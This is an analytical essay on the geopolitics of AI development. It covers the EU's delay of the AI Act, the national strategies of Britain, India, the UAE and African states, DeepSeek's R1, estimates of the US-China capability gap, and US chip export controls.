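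Until Europe can make competitive processors, the gigafactories will have to run mainly on imported ones, so in the short term they could increase the dependence they are meant to reduce. The Commission hoped to mobilise €20 billion for the gigafactories, while the project it cites for developing Europe's own processors has a budget of €240 million.

### What the EU changed in the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, Niestadt explains, the high-risk rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or other compliance tools were ready, and no later than a set deadline for each group of systems. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, dropped the link to standards and made the deadlines the fixed start dates.

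Parliament approved the result on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* took effect on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk rules would have started.

| Obligation | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
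| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
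| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay for high-risk systems has a lasting effect because a system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

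Lawmakers also loosened some rules without changing when they apply. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers also removed industrial machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules.

Not every change favoured industry. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained powers to inspect premises, demand access to certain AI systems and fine their operators. The duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including frontier models, kept their original start date of August 2025. This counts against reading the amendments as Europe joining a race to AGI. A government in that race would have relieved the developers of frontier models first, but the EU postponed rules for recruitment software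 and lifts.

### Why the EU delayed the rules

In the regulation, lawmakers justify the new dates by saying that standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The passages that give this justification mention neither a race nor the United States. The explanation is credible, because a company will struggle to prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it.

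Politicians gave a broader reason for the law. The Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna calling it a step "towards a more competitive European Union". The Council traced the law to reports on the European economy by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. Draghi's report warned that excessive regulation could hinder EU companies "compared to other blocs", which is an argument about falling behind, but in business generally. The Commission has put forward ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects that include farming, chemicals and cars, so fear of losing an AI race does not explain all of them.

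American pressure is harder to assess. The Council does not mention it, but officials would have little reason to admit to it. The timing suggests that Vance did not start the process, since European leaders called for action on the two reports in October 2024, before Trump won the election. Vance's speech may still have made officials more willing to include the AI Act, but the official texts cannot show whether it did.

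Missing standards do not explain everything either, since lawmakers could have kept the Commission's proposed link between standards and start dates. They fixed the dates instead, so the rules could start before the standards are ready, or long after. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, had asked for the dates that became law. Its lobbying may have worked, but the dates were already in the Commission's proposal as outer limits, and the Council said it wanted legal certainty.

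Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated its original proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of the savings would come from relaxing the duty to train staff, and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay. Officials did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. The European consumer organisation BEUC said the changes went far beyond targeted modification.

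These savings are small compared with the cost of a gigafactory, although rules can also slow a company down in ways that administrative costs don't capture. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, supported the amendments but correctly noted that simplification alone "will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies". Postponing a rule helps an American company selling in Europe as much as its European competitor, and does not secure the supply of chips.

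The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says that the case for giving up regulation to win a race rests on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a durable lead, that rules slow development a lot, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer. He cites the Commission's plan as an example of the competitive thinking behind that case. But European officials relied mostly on the second assumption. They did not claim to have a lead to protect, and they insisted that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection. Abiri's evidence that leads vanish within months therefore does little to weaken their position. A stronger criticism would be that the rules did not slow development much, or that the delay will leave people less protected.

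### Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates

Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Ministers warned that the country could fall behind the United States and China, and wanted it to make AI as well as buy it. The plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommended a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030 and a new unit to support British companies. The government also encouraged American firms to build data centres there. It wants Britain to lead in a few parts of the industry and to have access to foreign suppliers for the rest.

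India puts more weight on independence. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion presented partly as a way to secure the country's technological sovereignty. The mission subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers and supports Indian models, including some for Indian languages. In Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke about access, saying that computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest in the Global South. India still needs foreign processors, so it is more independent in models than in hardware.

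The United Arab Emirates aims to be a world leader in AI by 2031 and sees the technology as a source of income besides oil. It has plenty of money and energy, but it needs American permission to import the best chips, so it has accepted dependence on the United States. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family, agreed to remove Chinese equipment as it sought American partners, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

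### African strategies

In 2026, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the worry about being late: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of how African governments present AI, quotes him at the start. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union, and rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and how detailed its institutional arrangements are.

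All fourteen strategies scored high on development. Nigeria, for instance, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Attention to safety varied much more. Six of the thirteen countries scored low, and only Nigeria and Morocco scored high. Where governments discussed risks, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about the concentration of power or about advanced systems that escape human oversight.

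The broad finding is believable, but the individual ratings are less reliable. Iluobe and Selvan do not mention having independent coders check them, and some of their judgements are hard to reconcile. They group Ethiopia with the countries that focus heavily on adoption, yet rate its strategy higher on safety than South Africa's, which they praise for its emphasis on governance. Thirteen of the fourteen strategies received the same score for institutional detail, so that measure barely distinguishes between them. The sample also leaves out the many African countries that have no AI strategy.

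The authors attribute the pattern to a "catch-up imperative", but they rated emphasis on development, not talk of rivals. A government can want AI for its clinics and farms without believing it is in a race. Abiy's remark fits this reading, since he feared missing the benefits, which could happen without a rival or an unreliable supplier.

Dependence on foreign AI received surprisingly little attention in the documents, given that Africa mostly imports its AI. Kenya's strategy was an exception and discusses "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms. Iluobe and Selvan argue that other governments should also worry about dependence, and that neglecting safety makes it worse. They cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African conditions, partly because of the continent's many languages. A country that cannot run its own tests has to rely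 on a foreign supplier's assurance that a model is safe.

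## DeepSeek's model of January 2025 and the measurement of the gap

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and seemed to have caught up with the United States, something most governments were still talking about doing. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step in writing before it answers. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show users all of this reasoning, and DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. DeepSeek also released R1's weights.

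### What the $6 million paid for

The reported training cost, about $6 million, caused at least as much alarm as the model. 80,000 Hours notes that American companies were spending tens of millions. The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives about $5.6 million. DeepSeek pointed out that this excludes earlier research and failed experiments. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $300,000. Many people nonetheless compared the $6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

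R1 was still an efficient model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training it took about a seventh as much computation as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven months older and scored lower. The estimate for Claude is speculative, and some of the saving was predictable, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year.

A week after the release, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, the largest such loss in American stock market history. Investors worried that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed few of them. The fall reflected their expectations of demand for chips, not a view about which country was ahead. Nvidia's shares recovered later that year.

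The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. The comparison conveys the surprise, but Sputnik was the first satellite, whereas DeepSeek was following OpenAI. R1 was also not unusually close to the frontier for an open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that it appeared 130 days after the first proprietary model with an equal or better score. For Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, the delay was only 71 days, yet it caused no comparable panic, presumably because Meta is American.

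### Opposite lessons from one model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued within days that R1 made export controls more important, because a company that could build such a model with a limited supply of chips would do more with a larger one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had supported this argument in 2024 by saying that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The leaders of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the White House to consider restricting exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules.

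Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew the opposite conclusion. 80,000 Hours lists him among those who said after DeepSeek that the controls had failed, and reports that he wants to sell China more chips to keep its developers on American technology. David Sacks focused on regulation and said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order, which in Sacks's view had hampered American companies without regard for whether China would do the same.

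The dispute over chips is hard to settle from R1 alone, because nobody saw what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to them. Both men also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Nvidia sells chips. Sacks's inference seems the weakest of the three, because R1 was evidence that the American lead was small but not that regulation was the cause. Biden's order mainly required frontier developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests.

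When the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks again said that the United States must not slow down through excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, complained that people respond to every such "DeepSeek moment" by proposing to sell China the compute to build even better models.

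### Turning scores into months

Most estimates of the gap in months start from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before.

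Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on this index, 5.2 points below the leader at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. At the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, that gap equals 5.2 ÷ 14 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months. Comparing release dates gives the same result. The first American model to score at least as well as Kimi K3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days, or about 4.4 months, earlier.

The close agreement makes the answer look more exact than it is. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3's score. An American model had matched the bottom of that range seven months earlier, and one had matched the top less than three months earlier.

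The size of the gap at R1's release depends heavily on how it is measured. The first American model to score at least as well as R1 on Epoch AI's index was the full version of o1, released 34 days earlier. But no Chinese model matched o1 on that index until Alibaba released an improved Qwen3 in July 2025, more than seven months after o1. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how long China took to catch up. Raschka also counts back from R1, but he uses a different index and gets 130 days, which dates the American lead from OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024.

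A month of lag also represents a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. At the pace before reasoning models, the 5.2 points between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 would have represented about ten months of progress. A lag measured in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

### Why recent estimates differ

Raschka compared the best open-weight model of December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with earlier proprietary models on a general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, made a similar comparison using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested older Chinese models on cybersecurity for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives the gap as a percentage instead of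 a delay, and Trump has given a round number.

| Estimate of the American lead | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | Raschka | Best open-weight model and earlier proprietary ones, general ability |
| 6–7 months | Barry | The same, cybersecurity |
| 4–7 months | AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones, cybersecurity |
| 7 months on average | Epoch AI | All Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025, general ability |
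| 2.7% | Stanford | Best American and best Chinese model, users' preferences |
| "At least a year" | Trump | The overall lead |

The first three estimates compare open models with closed ones. They serve as estimates of the national gap because the best open models are Chinese. But some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the best open model is not always China's best.

The measured gap also depends on what is tested, because a model can be close to the frontier in general but further behind at hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

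Developers can also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. The results a company chooses to publish are likely to make its model look even better. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored almost four points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol.

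The measured gap can differ by months depending on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found the widest gap on record, nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around the release of R1, less than four weeks later. These findings come from different tests, but they are compatible because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not.

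Raschka's method also does not show when the leader suddenly speeds up. Claude Fable 5.2 led his index in December with 368 points, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 93-day lag measures only how long ago an American model reached 337, so it would be the same if Claude had scored 500. This matters because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A gain of five points takes more than four months at the average pace.

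Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess, and the best models have about 1,500 points. A 2.7% lead is therefore roughly 40 points, which means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% although no model had changed. Voters also favour pleasant answers to ordinary questions, which a model can give without being good at research or hacking.

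Trump's figure is longer than nearly all the estimates based on released models, though Epoch AI found a maximum gap of 14 months. He might be right if one counts models that the public cannot use, but outsiders cannot measure that part of the lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* considers it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than their Chinese competitors. It adds that American companies often take months to release a model, while Chinese companies keep improving theirs on benchmarks.

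### Chips, money and users

The American lead looks much larger when measured by computing power than by test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one. Counting chips by location understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent chips in countries such as Malaysia. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that compute alone should leave China about 13 months behind, and distillation from American models accounts for much of why the gap in test scores is smaller.

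American technology companies also invest far more than Chinese ones, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. But money and chips are only inputs, and R1 alarmed people because DeepSeek had achieved so much with so little of either.

China looks ahead in adoption when measured by text processed, but far behind when measured by revenue. Chinese companies built seven of the ten models that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Yet providers of closed models took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, but the likely explanation is that developers use cheap open models for large volumes of routine work and pay for closed ones when quality matters.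 OpenRouter also attracts people who like to compare prices, so it is a poor guide to what most firms and consumers use.

### Qian on "but China"

Zilan Qian's essay on slowing down tries to explain why Americans feel that China is catching up when the indices keep showing it months behind. Qian describes a "but China" bundle, in which people add talent, electricity, data, commercial success, open models and adoption to the question of who has the best model. Because China seems to be ahead in at least one of these areas, Americans don't feel secure about any lead at the frontier.

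She argues that the supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data are weaker than they look:

- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.
- **Electricity.** Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, so the national total says little about how much is available for AI.
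- **Data.** Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese platforms keep much of their data to themselves. Progress also depends increasingly on specialised data for the later stages of training, which Chinese laboratories still buy.

Qian's evidence on talent is less conclusive than it sounds, because it follows people who had already moved to America. It leaves out young researchers who never leave China, a group that 80,000 Hours reports is growing. Qian also objects that China has less electricity per person than the United States, but data centres depend on spare capacity rather than the national average. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in The Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. Her main point, that electricity is of little use without chips, still holds.

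Qian concludes that the problem is largely psychological. People mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, and a few examples for the whole country. They then find the most frightening evidence the most convincing.

The best reply is that frontier tests do not measure what makes a country powerful, such as whether its factories use AI well or its army can rely on it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress". Wang used to think that China would win in the long run if it solved its chip shortage, because it had the electricity, the researchers and a better-coordinated effort to put AI to use across the economy. He has since become more doubtful because the gap in compute is widening, he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to compete with the best American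 ones, and Chinese entrepreneurs have to fear their own government.

Qian and her critics are partly answering different questions. She asks how much China's other strengths would help it overtake the United States at the frontier during a temporary slowdown. Her answer, "not much", is persuasive for most of those strengths. Her critics ask which country will be stronger in twenty years. If adoption decides that, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less, and the claim that every month counts becomes harder to defend.

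### The missile gap

Sputnik led to an earlier American argument about a gap. In late 1957 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States expected to have. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs helped the agencies cut their estimate, and by September 1961 they thought the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

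The forecasters had relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce, not on missiles anyone had seen. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. Qian describes similar errors, in which people treat ambitions and resources as achievements, and those with something to gain repeat the mistake.

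The analogy also fails in other respects. Americans in 1960 feared they were behind, whereas most officials today believe they are ahead and disagree about whether the lead is large enough. Soviet missiles were secret, but anyone can download R1 and test it, and its abilities turned out to be real. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because both sides agreed on what to count, whereas people disagree about whether to measure the AI gap by test scores, chips or users.

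The missile gap also does not prove that such alarms are always false. The Soviet Union matched the number of American intercontinental missiles about a decade later, after a build-up that was partly a response to the American one.

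## Chip export controls: one aim, two opposite policies

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to protect the American lead in computing power. Since August 2025, it has also licensed some of those sales. Officials have defended both policies as good for American leadership.

Chips are easier to control than ideas or software because they are physical goods that very few companies can make. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and 80,000 Hours notes that the American and Dutch governments have kept them out of China since 2019. AI chips also need specialised, very fast memory, which Chinese factories cannot make in sufficient quantity. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the American government can also require a licence for certain chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A shortage of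 chips hurts developers' research as well as their sales.

### From restriction to licensed sales

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips, computers containing them and many of the tools for making them. The announcement from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave mainly military reasons, such as the use of these chips in developing weapons of mass destruction and speeding up military decisions, but also mentioned surveillance. One official cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the announcement made no argument about who would reach AGI first.

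Nvidia then redesigned its chips to stay just inside the limits. It cut the speed at which they exchange data with each other from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the new versions to China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek used H800s. In October 2023 the government closed this gap by basing the limits on total processing performance (TPP), which measures how much calculation a chip can do, and on how much it can do for its size. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad. Nvidia responded with the H20, which does far less calculation but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them.

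In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of fast memory and more chipmaking tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) said that China had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, and that such an industry would strengthen its armed forces. President Biden's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world to stop China from getting chips through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

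Trump's officials also restricted the H20 at first, but in August 2025 they approved its sale to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 as well, with 25% going to the government. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

Officials used to refuse licences to export the H200 to China by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now judge each application separately. Exporters must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito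 and Sergi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Under the new limit, Nvidia would have had to ship at least 4 million to American customers before it could fill those orders.

The Commerce Department gave a competitive reason for the change. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But trade bargaining and revenue explain the sales at least as well. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the government held back new controls during tariff talks with China. In July 2025 the government lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets, and it approved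 sales of the H20 a month later. Trump himself emphasised the government's 25% share of the sales revenue.

### The case for denying China chips

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for tighter controls. The company expects AI to be powerful enough by 2028 to shift the military balance between nations and to let governments carry out repression that now requires large numbers of people. It therefore thinks democracies must have the best models. In its view, Chinese companies have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but not enough chips.

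The argument depends on compute producing a growing lead. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its advantage should grow as models do more of the research. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and copying American models through distillation. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stops these practices.

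Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has closed these routes, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba also sell cheap, good-enough AI across much of the world. They can export Chinese chips because American chips meet part of China's own demand.

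Anthropic adds that close competition would push companies to release models without enough testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. A large lead would give both more time, but it would not remove the pressure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put on each other. Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, and the figure depends on stopping distillation as well as controlling chips.

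### The case for selling

Jensen Huang of Nvidia also says that America has to win. In written testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, he said the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). David Sacks made similar arguments while he was at the White House.

On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips build their software around them and find it expensive to switch. Their purchases help pay for Nvidia's research and leave Huawei with fewer customers. Cutting them off gives Huawei a protected home market where it can improve until it can compete with Nvidia in other countries. Businesses made a version of this argument from the start. In the comments on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would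 replace American ones.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, describes a precedent. In 1998 he voted to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered.

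The comparison with satellites is persuasive, but chips are harder to replace. A foreign company could build a satellite with parts from other suppliers, while nobody in China can yet replace ASML's best chipmaking machines. The satellite precedent is therefore more worrying over twenty years than over three.

### What counts as winning

At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, said the race was "not simply about market share" and that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang talks mostly about whose technology the world uses. Both men can sincerely want America to win and still disagree about whether to sell chips to China.

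The two sides disagree partly about how much time is left. If decisive AI arrives by 2028, Huawei's position in 2035 matters little. If companies will compete for decades, a strong Huawei could harm America more than a Chinese lab that catches up a few months sooner. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but its argument depends on something close to one, a point after which the leader keeps pulling away.

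The sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Anthropic wants the United States to export AI to almost everyone except China. Huang told the senators that America should get the most advanced chips first, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. They still disagree about whether China should be able to buy or rent chips slightly below the best.

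### Does denial hold China back?

China is making many more AI chips, but still few by American standards. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both reports can be right because Nvidia is growing faster and its chips are more powerful.

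Huawei's main problem also seems to be supply. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes, losing some customers to Nvidia will not slow it down much.

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much, because China uses so many American chips. 80,000 Hours expects those chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. These ratios are rough. Anthropic cites a study which found that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China, less than the advantage 80,000 Hours thinks the country already has.

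Chinese companies get American chips both legally and through smuggling. This year they legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits and are normally used for gaming and design. Smuggling is also substantial. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from there and Singapore fell by about 80%.

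Renting chips abroad is the biggest route around the export controls. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to fly home with a finished model.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Anthropic chose quotations that support its case, and a company that wants more chips has reason to complain. But these executives are more believable because they are contradicting the claim by Chinese officials and state media that the controls are futile.

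The controls have clearly reduced China's computing power. Their effect on Chinese models is less certain, because part of the shortage is made up by distillation, which chip controls can limit only indirectly.

### Renting and the rule of November 2026

The US government was slow to act on rented chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the government's 2023 rule covered chips exported to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule added to the confusion. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries without the required licences until the government issued guidance at the end of May 2026.

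The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and extended export controls to rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company. The rule also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. It covers chips already installed, and operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the government thinks chips sold there are more likely to end up in China. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

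"Significant" means more than 12 million points of TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The engineers who flew to Malaysia probably rented about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server, so the rule would have covered their rental if the chips were comparable to H100s or H200s. But a company could still do useful work below the limit. At DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million chip-hours, 750 similar chips could train V3 in about five months. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a company could perhaps also stay under it by renting from several unconnected providers.

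The November rule is the most direct official statement of the denial argument. The 2022 announcement mostly concerned weapons and surveillance, while the new rule aims to stop companies from China and other "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the same administration had opened the way for H200 sales.

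### Beijing's response

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the 2022 controls by accusing the United States of abusing export rules to preserve its technological hegemony and hold back Chinese companies. Beijing has retaliated by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers need for advanced products. It has also used competition law, requiring Nvidia in 2020 to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In September 2025 the competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken those terms.

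China's policy of self-reliance in chips predates the controls, but the controls made it more urgent. According to the Congressional Research Service, China launched its national plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030 in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules. The US government itself says China responded to the restrictions on chipmaking tools by funding domestic toolmakers and more research.

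Beijing's reaction to the H200 is the hardest evidence for supporters of sales to explain. To protect its domestic industry, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the chip, and it reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not sold any to China by late February 2026, more than two months after Trump's announcement. Sacks complained that China was "rejecting" the chip.

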